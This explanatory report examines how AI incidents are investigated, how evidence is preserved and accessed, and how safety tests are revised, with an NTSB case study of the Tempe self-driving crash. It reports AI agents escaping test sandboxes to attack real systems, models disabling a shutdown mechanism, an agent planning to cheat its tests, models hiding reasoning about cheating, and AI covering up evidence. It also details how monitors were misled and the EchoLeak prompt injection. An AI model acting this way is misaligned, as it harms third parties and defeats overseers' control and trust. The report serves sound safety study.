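# Independent investigation of AI incidents and the revision of safety tests

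## AI incidents, investigations and test requirements

An AI incident investigation examines why an AI system caused harm or escaped the limits people had set for it. Its purpose is to prevent a recurrence, which can involve changing the tests that later systems must pass. Aviation has had specialist investigators and laws to protect their work for decades, but AI has few of either. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, judged that incident investigation and analysis remained immature in the field. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and investigators then had to account for the test as well as the agents.

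Tests before release cover only the failures someone has thought of. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists what they miss: behaviour that emerges only in use, attacks by outsiders, and uses nobody planned for. Incidents therefore also provide evidence about the tests, if someone collects it and someone with the right authority acts on it.

### Incidents, near misses and evaluations

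An *AI incident* is an event in which an AI system's behaviour or failure causes harm, or breaches a limit set for it. For example, it is an incident if an online shop's chatbot promises a customer a refund that the shop does not give, and the customer loses money by relying on the promise. A *near miss* is an event that could have become an incident but caused no harm. It would be a near miss if the chatbot drafted the same false promise, but a clerk happened to read the draft and deleted it.

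An *evaluation* is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. For example, the shop might ask the chatbot 200 old customer questions and count the answers that contradict its refund policy. An *evaluation requirement* is a rule about which evaluations someone must run, how they must run them, and what result is acceptable. The shop's manager might set one by forbidding the release of any new version of the chatbot that contradicts the policy in more than two of those 200 answers. If the customer had asked about a gift voucher and none of the 200 questions covered vouchers, the chatbot's pass would have been legitimate, and the remedy would be to add voucher questions to the test.

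Official definitions differ mostly in how they treat events that caused no harm. Many regulators borrow terms from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Its paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) limits "AI incident" to events that cause actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. It classifies events that could plausibly lead to such harm, including near misses, as "AI hazards". Wei and Heim count near misses as incidents and reserve "issue" for a system flaw that has not yet led to any event.

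Legal definitions are narrower, as a comparison by Sidhu and colleagues shows. A "serious incident" under the EU AI Act requires harm that has already happened. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on developers of the most capable models, also mostly requires death, injury or catastrophe. However, it also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behavior. So if an agent leaves its test environment and its operators catch it before it damages anything, the event is an incident in the wide sense and a hazard in the OECD's terms, but it would probably fall outside the EU's definition of a serious incident.

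The best argument for the wide sense comes from aviation. ICAO's *Manual on Protection of Safety Information* (2016), guidance from the United Nations agency for civil aviation, notes that the difference between an accident and a serious incident "lies only in the result". The causes may be identical, and an investigator can learn as much from a flight that landed safely. Mature high-risk industries systematically collect reports of near misses for this reason, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. However, the people who sort alerts from automated monitors already struggle with the volume, and a definition that included every harmless slip would add to it.

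### Three kinds of inquiry

A serious incident can prompt several inquiries at once, and the people running them need different things from the same witnesses and files.

*Post-incident investigation* aims to prevent future incidents. Annex 13, the part of the international aviation rules that governs accident investigation, makes prevention the sole objective, and ICAO tells states to keep any proceeding that apportions blame separate from the investigation. The word "cause", as used in this context, does not imply fault. In enforcement, a regulator or prosecutor tries to establish whether someone broke a rule, and can then impose a fine, issue an order or bring a criminal charge. In litigation, someone who has suffered a loss sues for compensation, and a court decides who owes whom how much. In the shop example, an investigator would want to know why no test question concerned vouchers,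 a consumer-protection agency would want to know whether the promise broke the law, and the customer would want to know when the money will arrive.

These aims first conflict over whether witnesses will speak candidly. ICAO reasons that witnesses will be reluctant to talk openly to investigators in future if their statements are used in disciplinary, civil or criminal proceedings. Its rules therefore forbid states to release certain records for purposes other than investigation, unless a designated authority decides that the case for disclosure outweighs the likely damage to this and later investigations. The protection covers witness statements, cockpit voice recordings and the investigators' own opinions, but not flight data recorder readings, and the final report is public.

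The distinction between facts and testimony matters for AI because some researchers think the same evidence can serve everyone. *AUDITA* (2026) proposes certified records of what AI agents do, to be used for two kinds of analysis. CAST, a blame-free method from safety engineering, examines why and how an accident happened, while liability, insurance and regulation also require an account of who caused it and by how much. Using the same record for both seems right for machine logs, and resembles how aviation treats flight data. But it does not protect an engineer who knows that a colleague waived a test and will say so only if neither of them can lose their job over it.

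Safety investigators and prosecutors can also conflict over access to evidence. Under the aviation rules, the lead investigator has unhampered access to the wreckage and all relevant material, without waiting for a judge's consent. Prosecutors may want the same flight recorder as evidence, so ICAO suggests that a judicial official carry it to the laboratory, which gives investigators the data while the court keeps custody. After an AI incident, most of the evidence is on the developer's servers. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) distinguishes three levels of access: the model and its training data, only the logs, or only inputs and outputs. The developer decides which level an outsider gets, unless a law says otherwise. Compulsory powers can secure access, but witnesses may not speak freely to an agency that can both compel and punish, even if it obtains complete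 files. ICAO classes information that investigators obtained by compulsion as highly sensitive, since it may conflict with the right not to incriminate oneself.

Fear of lawsuits shapes how companies investigate cybersecurity breaches. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on more than sixty interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and regulators. In the United States, companies can keep communications with a technical expert out of court if a lawyer hired the expert to help give legal advice, so they routinely put a lawyer in charge of the response to a breach. According to the interviewees, these lawyers tell forensic firms not to recommend improvements, restrict their direct contact with the client's staff, and prefer firms that do not know the client's network well. The interviewees also said that lawyers often refuse to give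 insurers, regulators or the police anything in writing, and increasingly instruct the forensic firm not to write a final report.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, argues that there is no reason AI should be immune to this. The argument is by analogy, since the interviews concerned data breaches and ransomware. But the same incentive to avoid written findings exists wherever a plaintiff could use them as evidence, and findings that nobody writes down cannot be used to revise safety tests.

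One answer is to build separate reporting channels for learning and accountability. Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries in the United States and found that systems rarely pursue both goals, because they call for opposite designs. Few people will volunteer a report to an agency that may fine them for it. Wei and Heim suggest a voluntary system for learning alongside one in which citizens' reports can trigger audits. *Beyond Training* (2026) discusses a similar proposal by the legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis, who would separate incident reporting under the EU AI Act from liability and create independent investigation authorities.

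The objection to secrecy that protects witnesses is that it can also shield the company and leave an injured person with no evidence to bring to court. To address this, Schwarcz and colleagues propose making material from the incident response confidential, whether or not a lawyer was involved, but requiring the company to disclose specific forensic evidence and analysis. Of the proposed remedies, this looks the most promising for AI because it protects only frank discussion of the facts and leaves the facts themselves open to courts and regulators.

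### Where an evaluation requirement sits

Even a candid investigation with full access does not change a test by itself. In aviation, investigators make recommendations, and the civil aviation authority, which writes the rules, normally carries them out. AI investigators often have no single authority to send recommendations to, because an evaluation requirement can appear in any of four places.

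A test requirement can be set by statute. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them. Only the EU's legislators can amend that duty, except for details they have delegated to the European Commission. A statute binds every company it covers, but it changes slowly.

A statute sets general requirements, and a standard or code of practice usually explains in more detail how to meet them. Expert committees amend standards, which often takes years. Independent drafters convened by the European Commission's AI Office wrote the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and revising it would need the participation of that office and, in practice, of the companies that signed it.

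A company safety framework, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, is a developer's own policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. The framework applies only to that company, whose leadership can rewrite it in a day, either to tighten or to loosen it.

The next level below these is the protocol of the body that runs the test, which may be a government institute, a contractor or a team inside the company. The protocol sets the tasks, the computer environment and the grading, and the body's staff can change it whenever they like. On 4 September, for example, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that ranks AI models, corrected answer keys, reported which test data it holds back so that developers cannot tune their models to it, and changed the grading of one coding test so that slow but correct code no longer fails. These were routine updates, not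 a response to an incident, but they show how a test result can change without any change in law or company policy.

Incident findings can feed directly into test protocols. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) describes a collection of failures by AI agents whose records are used to create new test scenarios. The registry also sorts each failure by mechanism, such as a hidden instruction in a web page that redirects the agent, so testers can see which mechanisms their existing tests don't cover. But no one is obliged to pass an improved test until a statute, a code or a company framework refers to it.

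### Revision time

Five dates track an incident on its way to a changed requirement. The shop's chatbot can again serve as the example, with invented dates.

| Date | What it marks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Event | First day on which the system caused harm or breached a limit | 1 March |
| Detection | First day on which someone recognised the failure | 11 March |
| Outside access | First day on which an outside investigator could examine models, logs or records | 21 March |
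| Report | Day on which the investigators published their findings | 20 April |
| Changed requirement | Day on which the changed evaluation requirement took effect | 30 April |

*Revision time* is the number of days from the event to the day on which the changed requirement takes effect:

revision time = date of changed requirement − date of event

In the shop's case, the rule changed 60 days after the incident. It took 10 days for anyone to notice the incident, 10 more for an outside investigator to get access, 30 to investigate and 10 to change the rule. Measuring each stage separately is useful because slow investigation and slow rule-making need different remedies.

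Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem how to decide when a single AI incident begins and ends, and whether a recurring failure counts once or many times. Counting from the first known occurrence gives the longest and least favorable figure. Detection often depends on luck, and they cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The dates can also fall out of order, as when a company tightens a test before any outsider has published anything, but revision time is still measured from the event to the change.

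If no requirement has changed, revision time is still open, and we know only that it exceeds the days elapsed so far. A pause in training does not close it, because the old test may still apply to the next model. A new test introduced after the incident closes it only if someone ties the change to the finding.

Existing deadlines cover only parts of the time between an incident and a revised safety test. The EU AI Act gives companies between 2 and 15 days to notify an authority of a serious incident, depending on the harm, and SB 53 gives them 15 days, or 24 hours where death or serious injury is imminent. The event still has to be investigated after notification. In aviation, ICAO sets a target of twelve months from the accident to the final report, with an interim statement if investigators miss it. Changing the rules takes additional time.

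### The pace of model releases

Whether 60 days or a year is fast depends on how many new models are released in that time. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports an analysis by Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many benchmark results into a single capabilities index. GPT-4 led the index for about a year, until another model displaced it in February 2024. The leader has since changed 17 times, and the median time in the lead was about seven weeks.

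The index tracks the frontier of the whole field. A single company's releases are a closer measure of the pace a company framework has to keep up with. Anthropic released major models on 9 June, 24 July, 1 September and 22 September 2026, with gaps of 45, 39 and 21 days. Anthropic's *Announcements* page gives 9 November as the date of the next, Claude Fable 5.2, 48 days later. The four gaps average 38 days.

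This count is conservative. It treats Fable and Mythos as one release because Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes them as the same model with different safeguards. It also leaves out smaller models, such as Sonnet 5, announced on 30 June in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026), and Haiku 5.5, which CNA's *Anthropic unveils new Fable, Mythos models as competition heats up* places in October. Including Sonnet 5 would split the 45-day gap into gaps of 21 and 24 days.

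Other developers release models at a similar pace. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* dates GPT-5.5 to April 2026, GPT-5.6 to July and GPT-6 to early September. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 followed on 17 November, and that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagships within ten days that month. TecAdmin is a technical how-to site, and its roundup took the dates from the vendors. ETV Bharat's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expects progress to accelerate again in 2027, though he was speaking at a partner's sales event.

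At these rates, if an investigation took the full year allowed by the aviation target, the lead on Epoch's index would change about seven times and Anthropic would release nine or ten major models before anyone began to amend a rule. Even the shop's 60 days is longer than any gap between releases in Anthropic's series, so at least one major model would have been released under the old test. Release dates may also make rule-making look timelier than it is. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking an evaluation at the time, and a requirement that applies only on the day of release would not have covered them.

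## What investigators need to see, and what each kind of access can show

Before revising a test after an incident, investigators have to work out why the system failed, and what they can learn depends on what they can examine. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists the records that developers should keep before an incident. In July 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI systems, proposed the questions that outside researchers should answer afterwards and the access they would need.

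### Causes, records and questions

Ezell and colleagues borrow from aviation, where analysts trace an accident from the crew's error back to the working conditions and management decisions behind it. They sort the causes of an AI agent's failure into three classes. *System factors* are fixed features of the agent, such as its training data, the human feedback it learned from, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), and the code that connects the model to its tools (the scaffolding). *Contextual factors* are specific to a particular task, such as a vague request, a tool that stops working, or a web page with hidden malicious instructions. *Cognitive errors* are the agent's visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act, and the term does not imply a human-like mind.

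A single incident can have causes in all three classes. Suppose the shop's chatbot looks up orders in a database that sometimes rejects its requests. After one rejection, it guesses at the refund terms instead of saying that it could not find the order. The rejected request is a contextual factor and the guess is a cognitive error. If human raters rewarded confident answers during training, that would be a system factor. To address these different causes, the manager could run the 200-question test with the database switched off, or could fail confident guesses even when they are right.

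To establish which causes applied, Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep three groups of records.

| Records | What developers should keep | Causes they help to test |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Prompts, outside content the agent read, reasoning text, actions, and the inputs and outputs of each scaffolding component, with timestamps | All three classes, depending on the item |
| System documentation | Exact version, training methods and data, evaluation results, and a log of changes between versions | System factors |
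| Tool information | Tools and their versions, permissions, attempted actions, errors, and the state of each tool before, during and after use | Contextual factors |

In the logs, user prompts are relevant only to context, while the model's reasoning text and actions are relevant to all three classes. The developer would keep most of this information until an investigator asked for it. An ordinary incident report would include a redacted log, the exact version of the system and a description of its tools.

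Ezell and colleagues illustrate the value of these records with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an email with hidden instructions extract private data. The public advisories describe the attack but do not show whether the model mistook the hidden instructions for the user's, or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. The first failure calls for a test of whether the model can tell who an instruction came from, and the second for a test of whether it refuses malicious instructions.

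METR's framework focuses more on what an agent tends to do. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises its questions about scope and root cause. On scope, investigators should establish which models took part, under what conditions, with which safeguards on, and how the agent's reasoning changed during the incident. They should also ask whether the agent deceived people, whether copies of the model colluded, and whether it would have gone further in other circumstances. On root cause, they should ask whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedy would reliably address its source.

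Records alone cannot show what an agent would have done in other circumstances, so METR wants investigators to have broader access. According to The Decoder, they would run every model involved, see complete transcripts or environments, interview staff, and search the training data with classifiers, which are models prompted to sort text. For deeper inquiries, they would also use *ablations*, experiments that remove one part of the training data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR expects this to take weeks or months and suggests narrower investigations first, so the public gets basic facts sooner.

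### Transcripts and chain of thought

A *transcript* records a model's inputs, outputs and tool use during one run, along with its reasoning text if the developer keeps it. It can show what the model did, in what order, and what it had read just before. A large enough collection of transcripts can also show how often similar things happened, if the collection is complete and someone searches it well.

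In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models, taking hacking tests that should have had no internet connection, broke into real systems. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had found three. Staff found the fourth only when they were assembling transcripts for METR and noticed a set that the search had missed. Preparing to give METR access therefore led to a more complete count before METR had reported anything. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, with Claude reviewing the 9.2 million that a simpler filter had flagged, and found no other incidents as severe.

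A transcript does not establish why an agent acted as it did. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of an agent that deletes the code monitoring it. A filter that holds destructive commands for a user's approval should be enough if the agent was confused and only meant to speed up a program, but an agent that meant to escape oversight would work around it. The post collects ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to have an innocent explanation. In one, models disabled a shutdown mechanism while solving mathematics problems, but stopped doing so once the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority.

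For the developer, the main drawback of sharing transcripts is the risk to privacy. Users' transcripts contain personal details, and the transcript of a break-in may also contain the victim's data. Privacy is one reason companies delete logs. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers contracts under which they kept nothing.

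The *chain of thought*, the reasoning text a model produces before it answers or acts, is the most direct evidence of why it acted. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI agent whose chain of thought included a plan to cheat an evaluation by skipping the tests of its code. But the chain of thought can omit what drives a model's answers, and training can make this worse. When researchers penalised models for reasoning about such cheating, some hid the reasoning and continued to cheat. An investigator therefore needs to know whether the developer trained the model on its reasoning text, and only the developer's records can establish this.

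In July, Anthropic reported that its models had attacked real targets because they believed, as they had repeatedly written, that the targets were simulated. It withdrew that claim in September, after its researchers showed fresh copies of Claude Mythos 5 each tool output from the incident separately. The copies judged 79% of the outputs likely to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly judged new evidence that way in only about 1% of its actions.

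The same text misled an automated monitor, which flagged around 1% of Mythos 5's actions when the chain of thought was included and about 50% when it was not. Investigators must use AI to read transcripts at this scale, and they would benefit from running the analysis both ways. Developers treat reasoning text as confidential, and METR (2026) puts hidden chains of thought in the same sensitive class as the outputs of unreleased models.

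### Running the same model again

Access to the model lets investigators change one thing at a time and see whether the behaviour changes too. The simplest experiment is to stop a transcript partway and question the model, but the answers are poor evidence. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes 56 models built with hidden behaviours, such as secret political loyalties, that they do not disclose when asked directly. Anthropic found that the wording of the question also affected the answers. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary question, and in 27% when the question included a promise that no operator would read the reply.

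Investigators learn more when they can edit the evidence the model sees and let it continue. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had almost the same name as its fictional target. When researchers restarted the run from key moments, the model acted against the company about 69% of the time. Adding a registration record that showed a long-established business left the rate at about 67%. A banner saying that access was not permitted cut it to about 23%, and most of those actions were harmless reading. An explicit note from the operator cut it to zero. The model held back when it had reason to doubt its authorisation, but not when it had proof that the target was real. A tester could turn this finding into a new test question.

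UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, built environments in which it could vary twelve factors independently. It tested many combinations on multiple models and estimated how much each factor affected the rate of unsanctioned behaviour. Experiments like these can identify what triggers a behaviour, but not where in training the tendency came from.

Rare behaviours take many runs to find. If a behaviour occurs in a share *p* of independent runs, the chance that *n* runs all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, that figure must fall to 0.05, which gives

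n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Share of runs with the behaviour | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The same arithmetic limits what a clean result can show. If an agent doesn't misbehave in *n* runs, its true rate of misbehavior may still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After 150 clean runs, for example, the rate could be 2%, and an agent that customers use 100,000 times would then misbehave about 2,000 times.

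This takes a lot of compute when tasks are long. The runs in Anthropic's incidents each took roughly 10 to 34 hours, so 2,995 runs of even 10 hours would come to about 30,000 hours of agent work. Running copies in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total compute. Investigators can avoid most of this work by restarting from a point in the transcript just before the crucial step, but they then learn only what the model does from that point, not how often a fresh run would reach it. Runs restarted from the same point also tend to resemble one another, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs.

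Even so, reruns can overturn a conclusion drawn from a single transcript. One of Anthropic's research models recognised the name of a real company during an attack and stopped. When researchers replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays.

Reruns are evidence about an incident only if they reproduce its conditions, and small differences can matter a great deal. A reminder to stay within the task's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came right before the model's next step, but in 40% when it came three turns earlier. A different model version, a missing tool or an extra safeguard could distort the result just as much. A model in a reconstruction may also conclude that it is in a simulation, which would be true there but was false in the original incident. Anthropic is cautious about its own replications for this reason.

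The developer has to keep the model available, sometimes without its usual safeguards, and give outsiders credentials that attackers could steal. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys, which gave access only to public models, and had later probed its systems. Developers may also refuse access. At OpenAI, METR could not query the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

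### Model internals

*Model internals* are a model's weights (the numbers set during training) and activations (the values it computes when it runs). *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics* (2019) proposed that measurements inside a model could help show where a failure came from. In 2024, Casper and colleagues argued that outsiders could not audit a model rigorously if they could only send it queries. Ezell and colleagues accept this and discuss how developers could safely provide deeper access.

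Investigators can use a model's internals to check what it says about itself. Anthropic used a tool that translates activations into sentences to examine 234 actions in which Mythos 5 had called its environment simulated. For 44 of them, or 19%, the translation described the environment as real, although the model had written nothing like that nearby.

Anthropic regards this as weak evidence. The tool can produce false details, and a translation such as "building a justification for continuing" may only describe the text the model is writing. Anthropic's researchers trust the chain of thought and answers to follow-up questions more, because they have more experience interpreting them. Internals can currently cast doubt on an explanation, but they can't establish a motive alone. Access to them is also the most dangerous kind for a developer to give, because anyone who copies the weights has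 the model.

### Training data and ablations

Training data can help show where a tendency came from. Investigators can first measure how often similar behaviour occurred in training and whether it became more common. Anthropic used classifiers to search Mythos 5's reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. In about 0.025% of episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that its environment was simulated. Someone picking episodes at random would need to read about 12,000 to have a 95% chance of finding one, so searching with classifiers is the only practical method. The behaviour became less common as training went on, and Anthropic found no single root cause.

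A count like this shows that the behaviour was present in training, but not that training on those episodes caused the incident. Testing for causation requires an ablation, which may mean returning to a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before it saw the episodes, and retraining without them. Researchers can't simply delete an example's influence from a finished model, because training has spread that influence across the weights and it has shaped everything the model learned afterwards.

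Goodfire, a company that studies model internals, did this with OLMo 2, an open family of models. One stage of training, which used pairs of preferred and rejected answers, had produced a harmful behaviour. Goodfire ranked the pairs by their suspected influence on that behaviour, removed the top 30,000 or swapped their labels, and reran the stage from the previous checkpoint. Outsiders could do this because the intermediate checkpoints and data were public, whereas only the developer has them for a commercial frontier model.

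Anthropic made a similar comparison, but added data instead of removing it. It compared the released Mythos 5 with a branch that started from the same checkpoint, midway through reinforcement learning, and was trained on more *alignment environments*. These are tasks that teach a model to respect limits, such as an impossible task that rewards the model only if it accepts failure. The released model averaged about 4.1 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, and the other branch averaged about 2.8. This suggests that more such training would have helped, but each average comes from only 60 simulated runs.

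A clean ablation also has to change only one thing. When Anthropic originally trained two versions of Mythos 5, the version without these environments also had new rewards that penalised unnecessary questions, so a difference between the two could have come from either change. Rare behaviours make comparison harder because they require many runs. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1% by the usual statistical standard (80% power at 5% significance) takes about 2,300 runs of each version, in addition to the retraining.

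Providing this access takes computing time and requires the developer to share confidential information. A company's training methods are among its most valuable secrets, and its training data may contain personal or copyrighted material.

### Developer records and staff interviews

*Developer records* are a company's documents on training, testing, deployment decisions and incident response. Investigators can use them, together with interviews, to learn why people built, tested and released the system as they did, which they cannot learn from any experiment on the model.

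Anthropic staff had weak evidence that the alignment environments made the model lazy, and employees found the version without them much more usable. That version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between earlier training runs, so the company released it. It now calls removing the environments a mistake. This may be the most useful finding in the assessment for anyone revising a test, because they have to decide how large a decline should block a release when the measurements are noisy.

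People's accounts have limits too. Staff may misremember, or sincerely repeat a theory that later proves wrong, as the worry about laziness apparently did. They can say what they expected a model to do, but this is not evidence of what it computed. Anthropic reports that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

METR puts information about architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents in its most sensitive class, above even hidden chains of thought. Ezell and colleagues warn that fear of liability can also discourage full reporting, a problem already seen with data breaches.

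### Preserving the evidence

Much of this evidence disappears unless someone saves it at once. In one of Anthropic's tests, the target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, while the agent was still working. Logs last longer, but not indefinitely. According to The Decoder, OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour in the Hugging Face incident to realise that its own models were responsible. Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January and came to light in August, long after a log kept for 30 days would have been deleted.

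The first thing to save is the exact model version, with its settings and safeguards, because a product may keep its name while the model behind it changes. Investigators also need every prompt, including the system prompt, and the scaffolding code. They need snapshots of the tool environment, including its files and the state of each tool, such as the contents of a shopping basket before the agent touched it. Timestamps let them line up the agent's log with the logs of the systems it reached. Without timestamps, it can be impossible to tell whether the agent caused a failure or reacted to one.

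Outside services are harder to preserve, since a live website will have changed by the time anyone repeats the run. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests that a language model could simulate the missing responses, though a poor simulation may change the agent's behaviour. Even a perfect copy would not guarantee the same result, because models' decisions involve randomness. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* cites work that treats this randomness as a fundamental limit on reconstruction. Investigators can still use a preserved setup to estimate how often the behaviour recurs.

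The agent may also tamper with the record. In October 2026 METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour and urged companies to treat their monitoring tools as critical to security. At a minimum, an agent should not be able to edit the only copy of its log.

Keeping all records indefinitely would preserve the evidence investigators need, but at the expense of users' privacy. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers keep records for a short period by default, extend it when an incident needs investigation, and store records longer for riskier uses, such as agents that make financial decisions. They would also restrict which customers can have contracts under which the developer keeps no records.

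### Access without releasing secrets

Developers can let investigators see confidential material without giving them copies. The most direct way is for investigators to work on the developer's premises and machines. A custom interface can also let them query selected model internals remotely without moving the weights. Ezell and colleagues recommend both, and cite the British and American government institutes that tested OpenAI's o1 model before release as an example of collaboration. Classifiers can similarly protect training data if the investigator writes the question and receives only counts and a few checked examples.

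The investigating organisation also needs its own controls. METR keeps sensitive material behind information barriers, so that its researchers can work freely with public models while only some of them handle a developer's secrets. Removing information from a report before publication (*redaction*) can protect users and trade secrets, but it also makes the findings harder for others to check. Anthropic partly addressed this by publishing the full Mythos 5 transcript.

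The weakness of all these arrangements is that the developer still controls the machines, the time available and, usually, whether investigators are invited back. A contract can limit that control. Anthropic's agreement with METR, for example, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. It can be extended, and its initial eight weeks are longer than any gap between Anthropic's major releases from June to November 2026.

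## Accident investigation of automated vehicles in the United States

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency, investigates every civil aviation accident in the country and selected accidents on roads, railways, waterways and pipelines. It can investigate without a company's invitation and compel companies to hand over evidence. Over the past decade it has applied the same methods to automated vehicles. In those cases its investigators usually got good access to evidence, but they had much less success in changing the rules for testing.

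### How the NTSB works

Congress created the NTSB in 1967 and made it fully independent of the Department of Transportation with a law passed in 1974. The department contains the regulators, including the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets vehicle safety standards and oversees recalls, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Part of the NTSB's job is to evaluate these agencies' work, and it would have a conflict of interest if it worked for them.

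The NTSB can subpoena documents and testimony and ask a federal court to enforce the subpoenas, but it gets much of its evidence through the *party system*. It invites organisations to join an investigation if their staff, products or operations played a part in the accident and they can supply technical expertise. A company sends engineers, and the NTSB excludes anyone who represents claimants or insurers. The parties help gather facts and may propose findings, but NTSB staff do the analysis and the board's members vote on the conclusions.

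This arrangement lets a company see evidence about its own product early, while injured people and their families cannot be parties. The NTSB's main safeguard is its power to expel a party. In April 2018, it removed Tesla from the inquiry into a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, after the company published information that investigators had not yet checked. An expelled company loses its influence on the inquiry but must still answer subpoenas.

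Federal law bars the use of any part of an NTSB accident report in a lawsuit for damages arising from the accident. The bar covers the board's analysis and its statement of probable cause, but not the factual reports that investigators write during the investigation. International aviation rules similarly protect investigators' opinions more strictly than flight data. A victim can still prove a case from the underlying facts, many of which the NTSB publishes in a public docket before it finishes its investigation. One item in the docket for the Tempe crash, the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, devotes 16 pages to the car's driving system. Twelve days before the board met to decide the cause, such releases allowed KPBS (2019), a public broadcaster, to report that the software had not recognised the victim as a pedestrian.

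An investigation ends with recommendations to named organisations, which do not have to comply. The law requires the transport secretary to answer in writing within 90 days, but the secretary can refuse to carry out the recommendations. The NTSB asks states and companies to reply within the same period. In the letters it sent after the Tempe crash, the NTSB (2019) warned that it would publish the replies and treat any marked confidential as no reply. It then grades each response as acceptable or unacceptable.

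Sources disagree about how well this works. Lung and Carlson (2026), in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*, report that transport companies typically adopt the recommendations. But Koopman, an engineer with about 30 years in self-driving safety, finds in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that many recommendations on highly automated vehicles get late or unsatisfactory responses, notably from NHTSA. Both can be right, since bad publicity probably worries an airline more than it worries a regulator that disagrees with the advice.

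### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had built the vehicle by adding its own driving system to a Volvo SUV. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB learned of the crash the next day and sent investigators. It made Volvo, Uber's group and Arizona's transport department parties to the inquiry.

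According to the NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber supplied data on the vehicle's preparation and all 39 minutes it spent on public roads. The data included video of the road and the operator, what the sensors detected, and how the software classified each object and predicted its path. Uber also produced a playback of the sensor data at the request of investigators, who used it to build a timeline.

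| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of Herzberg | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Outside the SUV's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, by turns | Stationary and moving along the next lane, by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
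| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the SUV's lane; software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the SUV's lane; software detects an emergency but holds back the brakes |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Hold ends; gradual slowdown begins and an alarm sounds |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | Operator takes the wheel at 39 mph |

The sensors detected Herzberg in good time. But each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, which showed that she was moving across the road. It also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only by continuously tracking someone it had already classified as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

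Uber's engineers had also worried that false alarms would make the vehicle brake violently. They therefore programmed it to wait one second before braking whenever avoiding a collision would take very hard braking, so that the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over. If the maximum permitted braking could not prevent the crash after that second, the vehicle slowed gradually instead of braking hard to reduce the impact. Volvo's emergency braking might have helped, but Uber had switched it off because Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other.

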